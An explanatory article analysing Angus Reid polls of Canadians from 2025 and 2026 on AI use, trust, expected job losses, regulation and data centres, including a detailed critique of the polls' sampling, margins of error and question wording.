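# Angus Reid Institute polls of Canadians on AI risk, use and regulation

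## Who runs these polls, and how are they taken?

The Angus Reid Institute (the Institute) is a Canadian non-profit that conducts and publishes public opinion polls. Since November 2025 it has published several polls on artificial intelligence (AI), asking national samples of adults about their use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, their hopes and fears for the technology, and the rules they want governments to set. A commercial firm with almost the same name, the Angus Reid Group (the Group), also publishes polls on AI. Both survey members of the same online volunteer panel, the Angus Reid Forum.

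### The Institute and the Group

The pollster and sociologist Angus Reid founded the Angus Reid Institute, a registered charity, in October 2014. The Institute's *About the Institute* lists two sources of money: an initial endowment from the Reid family, and funding for particular projects from other non-profits and selected partners in Canada. The Institute itself commissioned and paid for the AI surveys of October 2025 and May 2026.

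The Group is a market research firm that trades as Angus Reid and sells its services to banks, retailers, governments and others. It also uses its AI polling for marketing. Readers must give their contact details and agree to receive promotional messages before they can download the full report of *Canadians & AI*, a survey that the firm repeats to track changes in opinion.

The Angus Reid Institute's *How we poll* describes the charity and the Forum as separate entities, but the charity draws its respondents from the Forum's panel. Angus Reid, the commercial firm, calls the Forum "our proprietary, closed opinion community" on its site and claims more than 250,000 verified active members across Canada and the United States. The Angus Reid Forum's *About* page carries a message from its chairman, Angus Reid, who also founded the charity. These ties don't push the answers in one direction or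 another, but the shared panel makes agreement between an Institute poll and a Group poll weak corroboration, since any quirk in the panel's make-up will affect both.

### The surveys

The first of the AI surveys ran from 24 to 29 October 2025 with 2,028 respondents, and the Angus Reid Institute published the results on 20 November in *Artificial intelligence, real concerns* (2025). The Angus Reid Group uses the same survey as the first wave of its tracker (a wave is one round of a survey repeated with the same questions), so citing the November release and Wave 1 as separate polls counts one poll twice. Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* (2026) gives the same dates and sample size for Wave 1. The Group also reports that 35% of Canadians in February 2026 thought AI would make life easier, up four points, which is consistent with the Institute's October figure of 31%.

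Wave 2 was a new survey taken in February 2026, and the Group published it in March. Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* page on trust and regulation, a companion to that report, uses only the same two waves.

The Angus Reid Institute polled Canadians again from 7 to 11 May 2026, this time asking about regulation, jobs and data centres. It published the results in *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) on 2 June, the week the federal government planned to unveil its national AI strategy.

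Two further Institute releases are known from news coverage. The first, which Western Standard reported in June 2026, covers AI at work and may draw on the May fieldwork or on a separate survey. The second appeared by 9 July 2026 and covers use and inequality. The radio station VOCM credited it only to "a new Angus Reid survey", which could mean either organization, but 华侨网's Chinese-language item *人工智能使用量持续增长* (2026) names the non-profit Institute as the source. Neither VOCM nor 华侨网 gives field dates or a sample size. Both compare the results with "November", which must be the month of the first release, since the interviews for that release took place in October.

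| Field dates | Respondents | Publisher | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–29 October 2025 | 2,028 | Institute; also the Group's Wave 1 | 20 November 2025 | Familiarity, use, trust, expected effects on society |
| 11–18 February 2026 | 2,020 | Group (Wave 2) | March 2026 | The same topics, with a new question on skill |
| 7–11 May 2026 | 1,803 | Institute | 2 June 2026 | Regulation, jobs, data centres |
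| Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Institute | June 2026 | AI at work |
| Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Institute | By 9 July 2026 | Frequency of use, inequality, access to benefits |

The November 2025 release is the Institute's earliest known poll devoted to AI, so there are no known Institute polls on the subject from the first two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Ipsos interviewed 1,350 Canadians for Global News between 15 and 17 February 2023, and published the results in *Canadians Divided on Opinion of Artificial Intelligence ChatGPT* (2023). *AI Tools* (2024), by the Canadian polling firm Leger, compares the use of AI tools in February 2023 and February 2024. Neither can serve as an earlier wave of the Institute's series, because the samples and questions differ. The Institute did run a 2016 poll on technology and jobs in general, which The Link, a community newspaper, reprinted,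 but it did not single out AI.

### From panel to sample

The Angus Reid Forum's *Methodology* describes membership of the online panel as open to any adult in Canada or the United States, with digital advertising as the main means of recruitment. The Institute says the Forum also recruits through charities and non-governmental organizations. The Group's word "closed" presumably refers to the surveys, which only members can enter, with a username and password. New members confirm twice that they want to take part and fill in a profile with their age, gender, place of residence and other details. They earn points for each survey and can exchange the points for gift cards.

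For each poll, the Institute first draws up what it calls a balanced sample matrix, a grid of how many people of each kind it needs for the sample to resemble the adult population. It then picks members at random to fill the grid and invites them by e-mail. If too many members qualify, the Forum narrows the choice by how recently they took part in a survey, what they have answered on the topic before, and how good their past answers were. After the survey, it removes poor responses, such as those from people who rushed through or contradicted themselves.

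The people who answer never match the country exactly, so the pollster weights them. Members of groups that are too small in the sample count for more than one person each, and members of groups that are too large count for less. In the charts of the June 2026 release, 474 of the 1,680 respondents, or 28%, live in Ontario, which had about 38% of Canada's population at the 2021 census. Saskatchewan has 119 respondents, or 7%, but only 3% of the population. If these are raw head counts, as they appear to be, each Ontarian has to count as about 1.4 people and each respondent from Saskatchewan as a little over 0.4 for the national percentages to be right. The Institute probably interviewed extra people in the small provinces so that it could report their results separately.

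The Institute and the Group weighted the AI surveys to match the census on region, gender, age, household income and education. Past vote is not one of these traits, although the Forum lists voting behaviour among its usual adjustments.

Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster measures. A sample can contain the right number of 70-year-olds and still be unrepresentative if the ones who click on an advertisement and sign up for surveys are more at ease with computers than other 70-year-olds. This might not matter much in a poll about pensions, but in a poll about AI it could push the estimates of use upward, and weighting by age or income would not correct that. Nobody can tell from the published figures how large the effect is. The Forum puts internet access in North America above 95%, so people who are entirely offline can account for only a small part of it. People who are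 online but would never join a panel are harder to allow for.

### Why there is no margin of error, and how to work one out anyway

A margin of error describes the luck of the draw. Suppose a pollster picks *n* people from the whole population at random, so that everyone has the same chance of selection, and a share *p* of the population holds some opinion. If the pollster repeated the exercise many times, the results would scatter around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and 19 results in 20 would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of it. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when opinion splits evenly, at *p* = ½, where the standard deviation is 0.5/√*n*. The widest margin is therefore 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, or

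margin of error = 0.98/√*n*

A margin of error depends on picking people at random from the whole population, which an online panel does not do. For this reason, the Canadian Research Insights Council, the polling industry's professional body, holds that online surveys cannot have a margin of error, as The Canadian Press' *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* (2025) reports.

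The Institute responds to this criticism by saying that it invites a random selection of panel members. It does, but this doesn't meet the objection, because nobody knows the chance that any given Canadian was in the panel to begin with. The Institute's argument about telephone polls is better. Response rates have collapsed (the Institute cites a figure of 6% from the Pew Research Center in 2018), so pollsters who dial numbers at random hear from a small group who chose to pick up and talk. This is a good reason to distrust the margins of error that telephone pollsters quote, but it doesn't provide a margin of error for panel polls.

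In practice, Canadian firms publish a margin of error with a disclaimer. Leger's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the standard wording: a panel sample has no margin of error, but "for comparison purposes" a probability sample of 1,518 people would have one of at most 2.52 points. The Institute and the Group give the comparison figure, with the words "for comparison purposes only", but don't state that a panel sample has no margin of error. The Forum's methodology page describes the sampling as non-probability, yet begins its explanation of margins of error with the claim that all surveys have one. Ipsos instead quoted a "credibility interval" of 3.1 points for the 1,350 respondents in its 2023 poll, where the margin of error for a probability sample of that size would be 2.7.

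The formula is still useful as a rough guide to chance error, and it reveals a mistake in one of the margins reported for the October 2025 survey. With 2,028 respondents, the margin is 0.98/√2,028, or 2.2 points. The Angus Reid Group gives that figure, but the Angus Reid Institute gives 1.5 points for the same people and the same answers. A margin of 1.5 points would require a sample of (0.98/0.015)², or about 4,270 people, more than twice as many as took part. The margin shrinks as opinion becomes lopsided, so 1.5 points would be correct for an answer that only 14% of respondents chose, but a single figure for a whole survey is by convention the widest margin. The most likely explanation is a slip, perhaps a line carried over from a larger poll.

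The mistake matters most for changes over time. When two samples are independent, the margin on the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is 3.1 points for two waves of about 2,000 people each. A reader who trusted the 1.5-point figure would calculate 2.1 instead, and would take a shift of two and a half points for a real change when it could easily be chance. The share who expect AI to make life easier rose four points between October and February, which is more than the 3.1-point margin.

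Results for small groups within a sample are much less certain. For 100 people, the formula gives a margin of error of 9.8 points. The June 2026 release breaks its results down by vote in the 2025 federal election, and its charts include only 100 supporters of the New Democratic Party and 104 of the Bloc Québécois. Two groups of that size would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others, so the true uncertainty is a little greater than these figures, even before accounting for who joins a panel.

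The same release also gives two different sample sizes. The Angus Reid Institute's method note gives a sample of 1,803, but every chart with a stated national total has 1,680, and the regional counts also add up to 1,680. The Institute does not explain the missing 123 people. Quality checks might have removed them, though Angus Reid advertises a "scrub rate" of 4% for the Forum, which would remove only about 72 of 1,803. They might also have dropped out before the questions on AI. The difference barely affects the margin of error, which is 2.3 points for the larger sample and 2.4 for the smaller, and the Institute's rounded figure of 2 fits both. The missing answers could not overturn the main result, that 68% of Canadians want heavy regulation of AI. Ignoring weights, the figure would be 63% if all 123 had rejected that option and 70% if all had chosen it.

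## How do Canadians use AI, and what do they think it will do to society?

In October 2025, 65% of Canadians had used AI in their personal lives in the previous three months. The Angus Reid Institute's *AI questionnaire* (2025) defines use narrowly, as entering "a query or prompt" into a platform like ChatGPT and getting an output, so AI features that run inside other apps without a prompt don't count. A web search that brings up an AI summary is a borderline case, and some respondents may have counted it. The Institute asked about use at work separately, and only of people with jobs. It ended the interview with anyone who had never heard of AI, so the 35% who had not used AI in their personal lives in that period had all heard of it.

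### Who uses it

Among people over 54, 41% of men and 52% of women had not used AI personally. Among young people, 24% of both men and women used it every day. Use also rose with income. Of lower-income Canadians, 45% had not used AI, 18 points more than among those with household incomes above $100,000. In the higher-income group, 39% used it at least several times a week, compared with 24% of those with household incomes below $50,000.

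The income gap in non-use of AI doesn't seem to be "far wider" than the gap between young and old, as the Angus Reid Institute claims. People over 54 make up about two-fifths of Canadian adults. If roughly 47% of them didn't use AI and the national figure was 35%, then about 27% of younger adults didn't use it, an age gap of about 20 points. Some of the income gap is probably also due to age, because many people over 54 have retired and live on less than they used to earn.

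### What they use it for, and how far they trust it

ChatGPT was the most used AI tool in October. Of Canadians who used AI personally, 71% had used ChatGPT, compared with 40% for Google's Gemini, 22% for Meta AI and 21% for Microsoft's Copilot. Since 65% of adults used AI personally, about 46% of all adults had used ChatGPT.

People most often used AI for health and wellness advice, and more women than men did so. Men over 54 leaned towards news and current events, and women under 55 towards recipes and meal planning. In the February 2026 wave from the commercial Angus Reid Group, 37% of personal users had asked about health and wellness, 28% about meals, 26% about news, 26% about shopping and 24% about travel or events. The report's summary lists "Personal Growth and Relationships" first, at 50%, but that label is misleading because only 15% had asked for relationship or social advice.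 Health questions presumably account for most of the rest.

The ranking also depends on which uses the questionnaire listed. In October it offered 18 purposes, including pet care, fashion advice and research on charitable donations, but not writing, programming or a person's own studies. People who use AI mainly for the last three had to choose "other" or nothing.

In February, 57% of personal users described their use of AI as very basic, 32% said they knew how to guide it to better results, and 12% felt confident with advanced prompting or considered themselves highly skilled.

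In October, most AI users trusted what it told them about products, services and travel, but most did not trust it on news or health. The Angus Reid Institute attributes these views to "Canadians", but it asked only people who had personally used AI about trust, so the distrust comes from the part of the population more willing to use AI. Even among people who called themselves very familiar with AI, at least three in ten distrusted it on each of the four subjects. Leger (2025) also found that trust varied by subject in an August 2025 survey, where 64% would trust AI with simple household tasks and 36% with health advice. This gives the Angus Reid finding some support, because Leger is a separate pollster and asked its own questions.

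So the most popular use of AI is one that most users don't trust it for. People may be asking about a symptom and then checking the answer elsewhere, or they may be acting on advice they doubt. Angus Reid didn't ask which. It reports that about one in three frequent users had shared details of their personal lives with an AI platform, while fewer had shared financial information. In the same survey, 37% of respondents said they would be comfortable letting AI choose a product or service for them automatically.

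### Use since October

Later surveys measure AI use in two ways. The Group's headline figures count any use, at work or at home. The 35% figure for non-users in October and the Institute's July 2026 figure for heavy use cover only personal use.

| Measure | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in three months, work or personal | 68% | 70% | – |
| Daily or more, work or personal | 20% | 24% | – |
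| Several times a day, work or personal | 14% | 18% | – |
| Several times a day, personal only | 10% | – | 16% |
| ChatGPT, share of personal users | 71% | 71% | – |
| Gemini, share of personal users | 40% | 47% | – |

One chart in the February report lists "Daily" use at 24% and "Multiple times a day" separately at 18%. A later chart labels the same 24% "Daily or more", so it must include the 18%. That leaves 6% who used AI exactly once a day, the same share as in October. All of the growth in daily use therefore came from people who use it several times a day.

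The two-point rise in the share of people using AI at all could be due to chance, as the margin for samples of this size is about 2.9 points. The four-point rise in daily use and Gemini's seven-point gain exceed their margins of about 2.6 and 3.7 points. Between October and February, AI gained few new users, if any, but existing users used it more often. Use may keep growing, as 37% of users expected to increase their personal use over the next three months, and 27% of people who didn't use AI personally were at least considering it.

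VOCM reports that the share of Canadians using AI for personal purposes several times a day had risen from 10% to 16% by July. The Group's higher figure of 18% from February doesn't show that heavy use fell over the spring, because it includes use at work. The July sample size is missing, but the six-point rise would be within the range of chance only if the survey had about 150 respondents or fewer, and the Institute's national samples are more than ten times as large.

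In the July survey, Canadians with higher incomes and university degrees were more likely to use AI tools actively. Those with lower incomes and less schooling more often encountered AI output passively, through apps and built-in features, and 华侨网 adds that some weren't sure whether they were using AI. Lower-income Canadians who were non-users in October may therefore still have encountered it.

### What they expect it to do

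Canadians are mostly pessimistic about AI's effect on society. In October, 95% agreed that AI-generated misinformation would become one of the biggest challenges facing society in the next few years, and 78% agreed that AI would open a prosperity gap between people who are comfortable with technology and people who are not. Most also expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Only 31% agreed that AI "will make life easier for everyone", and 69% disagreed.

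The last two figures add up to 100 because the question was a forced choice. Respondents could strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, but couldn't answer "a bit of both" or "I don't know". Someone who had never thought about AI and misinformation, but found the idea plausible on reading it, counts towards the 95% the same as someone who worries about it every day. The figure is therefore good evidence that almost nobody rejects the statement, but little evidence of how much people care.

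The exact wording also matters. A person who finds AI useful may still reject "easier for everyone" because a neighbour lost a job. In Leger's August survey, 60% agreed with the weaker claim that AI improves efficiency. The pollsters' results are closer on fears of dependence, so the worry is evidently not limited to one panel. In Leger's survey, 83% feared that society would become too dependent on AI, and 88% agreed with a similar statement in the Group's February wave.

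The Angus Reid Institute also reports that 78% were worried about the energy AI uses. The published October questionnaire has no question about energy, so readers cannot check what people were asked. The figure may well be accurate, but it deserves less weight than the others until the institute publishes the wording.

The October questionnaire contains no mention of catastrophe or extinction, and the published results of the May 2026 survey include no question about them. The closest statement is "I worry that advanced AI could act against human values in my lifetime", which 86% agreed with in February. People worried about machines escaping human control would agree with it, but so would people worried about a chatbot that flatters a suicidal teenager or a program that turns down loan applicants because of their race. The word "could" also makes the statement easier to agree with, since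 respondents need only think it possible. The polls therefore don't measure how many Canadians believe that AI might kill large numbers of people, or how likely they think it is.

### The AI Perspectives Index

To summarize these attitudes, the Institute sorts Canadians into four groups with what it calls the AI Perspectives Index. It scores each respondent's answers to a set of positive and negative statements and divides the range of scores into bands. In October the bands came out as follows:

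| Group | Share | The Institute's description |
|---|---|---|
| AI Optimists | 11% | See AI as a force for good, but share worries about misinformation and privacy |
| Cautious Users | 32% | Score negatively overall, but see more benefits and use AI more |
| Pessimistic Skeptics | 34% | Score negatively overall and see fewer benefits |
| Alarmed Critics | 23% | Nearly unanimous that the costs will dwarf the benefits |

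The Index measures opinion rather than behaviour, so its group names can be misleading. A person can be placed among the "Cautious Users" without ever having used ChatGPT. The name also sounds mildly favourable to AI, although the group scores below zero.

The sizes of the groups depend on which statements go into the score. The Institute explains its scoring in a separate sheet. Of the questionnaire's nine general statements about AI, only two are favourable (AI will make life easier for everyone; AI is a force for good in society). Six are unfavourable, and one, about whether respondents can usually tell when something online comes from AI, is neither.

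As a simplified example, suppose each hopeful answer to the other eight statements earns one point and each worried answer loses one. A woman might think AI is a force for good and will make everyone's life easier, and not expect it to destroy more jobs than it creates or to act against human values. But she does expect more misinformation, too much dependence on technology, risks to privacy and a prosperity gap. Her score is 4 − 4 = 0. Most people would call her an optimist, and she would have scored +2 if the poll had included two more favourable statements she agreed with, such as ones about efficiency or medical research.

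Whether she counts as an optimist on her present score depends on the cut-off. She is in the top band if it starts at zero, but is a Cautious User if it starts just above zero. The pollster has to choose the cut-off because no natural boundary separates the two groups. The choice matters more with a statement like the one on misinformation, because when 95% of people agree, it lowers nearly everyone's score and barely distinguishes between them.

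The Index is still useful for comparing groups, since everyone faces the same statements and cut-offs. Optimists are about twice as common in the top income bracket as in the lowest (15% against 8%), and more common among men than women at every age. Even among young men, the heaviest users of AI, most are Skeptics or Critics. But the finding that only one in ten Canadians is an optimist depends as much on the Index's statements and cut-offs as on Canadians' views.

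### Have opinions changed?

The four-point rise between October and February in the share who expect AI to make life easier for everyone is larger than the general 3.1-point margin for two such waves. Putting the actual percentages, 31% and 35%, into the formula gives a more exact margin:

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69/2,028 + 0.35 × 0.65/2,020) = 0.029, or 2.9 points

The plausible range for the true change therefore runs from about one point to about seven.

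Opinion probably did shift, but only slightly, and the evidence is weaker than it looks. Both percentages are rounded, so the unrounded rise could be barely more than three points, and weighting somewhat increases the margin of error. The questionnaire also had nine such statements. If no opinion had changed, a gap this large would appear in any one statement about 0.7% of the time, but in at least one of the nine about 6% of the time (treating them as independent).

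In contrast, the share of Canadians who see AI as a force for good seems to have fallen. In February, Angus Reid found that about one in three saw AI as a positive force in society. In the Angus Reid Institute's May survey, 25% agreed that AI is a force for good, 52% disagreed and 21% strongly disagreed. The remaining 2% or so must have strongly agreed, for a total of about 27%. If "one in three" means 33%, the share fell by about six points, twice the margin of error. However, the May survey also covered job losses, regulation and data centres, and if those questions came first, they could have made the answers more negative. The two figures don't prove that opinion worsened, but they make it hard to argue that Canadians are steadily becoming more positive about AI.

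Most of the July results come from new questions, so they can't show whether opinion has changed since October. In July, 56% said AI was more likely to create inequality and 7% said it would promote equality, according to 华侨网, which leaves 37% who chose neither. In October, 78% had agreed that AI would create a prosperity gap, but that was a forced choice about a different claim, so the lower July figure doesn't show that people have become less worried. In July, 68% also rejected the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from AI, which the October poll did not ask about.

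The same goes for the 41% who worried that relying on AI would affect critical thinking and problem-solving, and the 36% who said it was getting harder to tell real content from AI-generated content. The closest October statements, about dependence on technology and being able to spot AI content, are worded differently. Of the July figures in the news reports, only the one for how often people use AI comes with an earlier figure for comparison.

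### Does using AI make people like it more?

The Group has published two interpretations of its February data. Its main report suggests that "increased usage is helping users recognize its practical benefits". In *AI Is Everywhere in Daily Life*, Eliopoulos, a managing director at the firm, points out that concern stays high even among frequent users and concludes that familiarity alone isn't reducing skepticism.

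The best evidence for the first reading is that 54% overall trusted the information AI gives them, compared with 77% of those who used it at least weekly. The Group reports this under the heading "AI Trust Increases with Usage Frequency", which suggests that use produces trust. But trust could equally lead to use, if people who trust AI keep using it and people who caught it in a mistake gave up. Income or education could also explain both, since people with more of either use AI more and may have other reasons to feel comfortable with it. Comparing users with non-users at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

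Daily use and the belief that AI will make life easier both rose by four points between October and February, but the increase in daily users is too small to explain most of the change in belief. Even if daily users were 40 points more likely than everyone else to hold that belief, which would be a very large gap, four more daily users in every hundred people would raise the national figure by only 1.6 points. The rest of the rise would have to come from people whose habits had not changed, or from existing users who became more optimistic over time.

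The age pattern in the May survey also fits the first reading poorly. Young adults use AI the most, but 28% of men aged 18 to 34 strongly disagreed that AI is a force for good, compared with 14% of men over 54. Among women the figures were 27% and 17%. Heavy use and a low opinion of AI can therefore go together in the same age group. This doesn't show that using AI causes people to dislike it, because young people may have other reasons for pessimism, such as the job market.

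A better test would be to interview the same people twice and see whether those who started using AI in between changed their minds more than those who did not. The Forum's standing panel would make this possible, but neither the Institute nor the Group has reported trying it.

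## What do Canadians expect for jobs, and what do they want governments to do?

Most Canadians expect AI to eliminate jobs, but the size of the majority depends on which answers the poll offers. The Institute has asked three times how technology will affect the number of jobs, using a different question each time.

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | New technology in general | 63% expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates |
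| October 2025 | AI | 86% expected job losses, 14% job creation |
| May 2026 | AI, over the next ten years or so | 45% expected significantly fewer jobs, 3% significantly more, 41% a mix of losses and gains |

In May, the remaining 11% or so either expected little or no impact or weren't sure. The chart in the Angus Reid Institute release shows 9% for one of these answers, though it is unclear which, and no figure for the other.

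### Why 86% and 45% can describe the same opinions

The October and May polls offered different answer choices, so the drop from 86% to 45% is no evidence that anyone changed their mind. In October, someone who expected AI to eliminate 100,000 jobs and create 80,000 had to choose between job loss and job creation, and so would have counted towards the 86%. In May, the same person could say that AI would bring some losses and some gains, which describes their view better. The May question also asked about a "significant" reduction, so people who expected a small net loss had another reason to choose a different answer.

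Both results could come from the same set of opinions. In May, 45% expected fewer jobs, 3% expected more, and the other 52% didn't take a side. If that 52% had been asked October's question, they would have had to take a side. About four in five of them (41 points) would have had to choose fewer jobs for the total to reach October's 86%. That is plausible, since 94% of those who took a side in May expected fewer jobs.

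Opinion could still have moved a long way in either direction between the two polls. Depending on how the 52% would have divided, the May answers are consistent with any result from 45% to 97% on October's question.

A September 2025 survey of workers gives a better idea of how severe people expect the losses to be. *Will AI automation really kill jobs?*, by the sociologists Schieman and Wilson, reports on 2,519 working Canadians surveyed through the Angus Reid Forum. Respondents read a forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The survey attributed it only to the head of a major AI company, who was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Of the workers, 16% thought this outcome very likely, 48% somewhat likely, and 36% not too likely or not at all likely.

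So only about one worker in six was confident that something this drastic would happen, a month before 86% of Canadians told the Institute that AI would reduce jobs on balance. Many of the 86% must have been thinking of slower or smaller losses. The 48% who answered "somewhat likely" are harder to interpret, because people might use that phrase for a chance of one in five or three in five. Since the respondents came from the same panel as the Institute's, this survey can help test whether the wording of the question affected the results, but not whether the make-up of the panel did.

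As a check on the Institute's panel, Leger's August 2025 poll found that 78% agreed that AI tools "threaten human jobs". Leger let people say they didn't know, and 7% did so or declined to answer. Leger's statement is weaker than the Institute's, because a technology can threaten jobs and still create as many as it destroys.

### Has worry about jobs grown?

The 2016 and October 2025 results are more alike in form. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Technology replacing workers* (2016), 63% were concerned and 37% were not, which adds up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no middle answer then either. The 23-point rise is far too large to be chance. But the Institute asked people in 2016 to think about software, drones, self-driving cars and self-service machines, and in 2025 it asked about AI. Some of the rise could reflect what "AI" brings to mind rather than a real increase in pessimism,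 and the two polls don't show how much.

The best evidence that worry has grown comes from another pollster, the Environics Institute, which kept its wording the same. According to its *Rising concerns about the impact of new technologies on employment* (2025), the share of employed Canadians worried about losing their own job to computers or robots rose from 27% in spring 2023 to 42% in spring 2025. Worry rose in every age group and was highest among the young. In 2025, 52% of workers aged 21 to 24 were worried, compared with 18% of those in their sixties.

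Environics also found that half of the workers who had used AI for their jobs were worried, compared with a third of those who hadn't. It concludes that growing familiarity with AI explains more of the rise than pessimism about the economy does, which had little connection with worry about automation once the researchers allowed for age, income and other traits. But familiarity can't be the main cause if it means using AI at work. In 2025, 37% of workers had done so. Even if none had in 2023, and using AI adds 17 points to the chance that a worker is worried, the increase in use would have raised the national figure by only about six points (0.37 × 17), while the actual rise was 15. Workers who have never used AI on the job must also have become more worried, perhaps because of the news or what they hear from colleagues. Environics acknowledges that factors other than AI exposure and the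 economy contributed.

In the May 2026 survey, people whose jobs AI might seem to threaten most were about as likely as others to expect significant job losses. The share was 45% among white-collar workers, 47% among blue-collar and service workers, and 44% among retired people.

Workers are less gloomy about their own workplaces. The Institute's June 2026 release on AI at work, as summarized in Travel Industry Today's *NO REAL IMPACT*, found that 54% expected more AI to bring both upsides and downsides where they work, 17% expected a very negative effect, and 11% expected a mostly positive one. Of those who had used AI on the job, 49% said it had made no difference to their productivity, 38% said it had made them more productive, and 29% said it had improved the quality of their work. These answers don't show that jobs are safe, because employers may see savings that staff don't, and the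 poll presumably left out people who had lost a job to AI and were out of work.

The federal government is more hopeful. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which it published in June 2026, aims to help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031 and promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people. These figures don't subtract jobs lost to AI, and the Angus Reid Institute points out that the leaked draft had no estimate of the net effect. A Canadian who expects a mix of losses and gains could believe the government will meet these targets and still expect fewer jobs overall.

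### How much regulation do they want?

In May 2026 the Institute asked respondents which of two statements came closer to their own view. Sixty-eight percent chose the statement that Canadian governments "must heavily regulate AI and tech companies, even if it slows development", and 16% chose the statement that governments should let technology companies regulate themselves. The remaining 16% were unsure.

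| Vote in 2025 | Respondents | Heavy regulation | Leave it to companies | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 604 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Liberal | 641 | 84% | 5% | 10% |
| New Democratic Party | 100 | 86% | 5% | 10% |
| Bloc Québécois | 104 | 71% | 11% | 18% |

The 32-point gap between Conservative and Liberal voters is real, but the New Democratic and Bloc figures could each be off by seven to nine points because so few of those voters took part. Conservatives are divided about how far governments should go, but far more of them support heavy regulation than would leave it to companies.

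The question offers no option between heavy regulation and self-regulation. Someone who wants AI companies to label generated images and protect children's data, but would otherwise leave them alone, wants neither. That person can say they aren't sure, which is untrue, or pick the closer option, and many people like this probably chose heavy regulation. The result is therefore good evidence that Canadians reject self-regulation, but much weaker evidence that 68% want rules that most people would call heavy.

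The phrase "even if it slows development" may not make the question tougher for many respondents. In the same survey, 73% disagreed that AI is a force for good in society, and many of them may see slower development as a benefit. A tougher question would mention a drawback that people would feel themselves, such as higher prices or longer waits for public services.

Leger mentioned no downside of regulation when it asked in August 2025 whether governments should regulate AI tools "to ensure they are used ethically and safely". Of those polled, 85% said yes (57% strongly and 28% somewhat), 8% said no and 7% didn't know. Few people will oppose using AI ethically and safely. The 85% also includes supporters of both light and heavy rules, so the lower figure of 68% in May does not mean that support fell over the winter.

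In the same poll, 83% agreed that companies need to do more to regulate the proper use of AI. Since 85% wanted government regulation, at least 68% must have wanted both (85 + 83 − 100; the match with the Institute's figure is a coincidence). Most Canadians, then, would like governments to set rules and companies to police themselves, so the Institute's two statements are not really alternatives for them.

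Leger also asked about specific measures. Eight in ten respondents wanted penalties for knowingly presenting AI-generated information as human-verified fact, and 73% would ban AI chatbots from children's games, websites and toys. When an AI tool causes harm, 57% would hold the company responsible, 18% the user and 11% the government.

At the time of Leger's poll, federal policy was moving away from regulation. The Canadian Press reported that Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, planned to emphasize it less. An earlier government's Bill C-27, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, had failed to become law before the 2025 election.

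In its June 2026 strategy, the Government of Canada promised new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and a certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. The chapter on protecting Canadians does not propose a general AI law to replace the lapsed bill. These measures go beyond self-regulation, but they are hard to describe as heavy regulation of AI companies.

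### Wanting rules from governments that can't keep up

In the May survey, 74% of Canadians said that AI is moving too fast for any government to regulate it in time, 14% thought governments could regulate it effectively, and 12% weren't sure. The question was about governments around the world, not Canada's in particular. When Leger asked whether Canada was keeping pace with other countries in AI innovation and regulation, 38% agreed, 22% disagreed and 41% gave no opinion.

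At least 42% of Canadians must both want heavy regulation and doubt that any government can keep up (68 + 74 − 100). These views are compatible, because wanting governments to regulate AI doesn't require believing they will do it well. People support speed limits even though they know the police miss most speeding drivers, because they expect the limits to slow some drivers down and think the roads would be worse without them.

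People who doubt that regulators can keep up with AI may want stricter rules for that very reason, either to set firm limits in advance or to slow the technology until regulators catch up. That would explain why the words "even if it slows development" put off so few people. Some respondents may also distrust both governments and technology companies, and have chosen governments as the lesser evil. The Institute didn't ask for reasons, so it's unclear which explanation is more common.

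Canadians are also wary of the government's own use of AI. Seven in ten said Ottawa should be cautious about adopting AI because of risks and unintended consequences, while 20% said it should actively invest in AI to streamline public services and operations. Support for active investment was 17% among people with household incomes below $50,000 and 33% among those above $200,000, though the second group had only 135 respondents. Here too the two answers are compatible, since a department can invest in a tool and test it carefully before the public uses it. The federal government already has an internal chatbot called CANChat and a translation tool for its staff, and it has tested a tool that answers questions on its public website.

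### Should companies pay for replacing workers?

Taxing companies that replace employees with AI is the most popular policy in the May survey. The Angus Reid Institute found that 79% agreed such companies "should be more heavily taxed by governments", including 44% who agreed strongly. In *Canadians Want AI Regulated — And Taxed*, Fric and Fournier (2026) describe Canadians as "remarkably united" on this. Support was 72% among both Conservative and Bloc voters, 86% among Liberals and slightly higher among New Democrats.

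Barely half of Conservatives chose heavy regulation, but many more supported a tax. This is partly because people could only agree or disagree with the tax, whereas 18% of Conservatives said they were unsure about regulation. Excluding those 18%, support for heavy regulation among Conservatives rises to 63%, still nine points below their support for the tax.

The open-ended answers to the September 2025 survey suggest another reason. Schieman and Wilson found concern about corporate greed and profit in many of the pessimistic answers. A voter who dislikes regulation in general may still feel that a profitable company should pay something when it lays people off.

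The 79% is better evidence of how people feel about such companies than of support for a workable tax. The statement didn't specify the rate, what the money would be for, or how a tax collector would distinguish workers replaced by AI from those who lost their jobs for other reasons. It also mentioned no drawbacks, such as companies moving the work abroad.

### Data centres

Canadians are more supportive of AI infrastructure in Canada than of having it near their homes. In May, 46% said the country needs domestic AI infrastructure to keep digital services under Canadian control, 25% said this isn't really a concern in a global technology economy, and 28% were unsure. But 68% would oppose a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home, and 15% would support one. Opposition was similar in cities (67%) and the countryside (73%).

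Support for data centres is much lower when Canadians are asked about their own community than about their province. In July, Leger asked 1,505 Canadians about data centres "in your province" for *AI Data Centres* (2026), and 44% were in favour and 42% against. Leger had just told them that the government planned a fully Canadian AI service that would need new data centres, which may have raised support a little. When the pollster Abacus asked about people's own community, 16% were supportive, almost the same as the Institute's 15%, according to Reevely and Hemmadi's *Most Canadians are skeptical of AI data centres in their communities* (2026).

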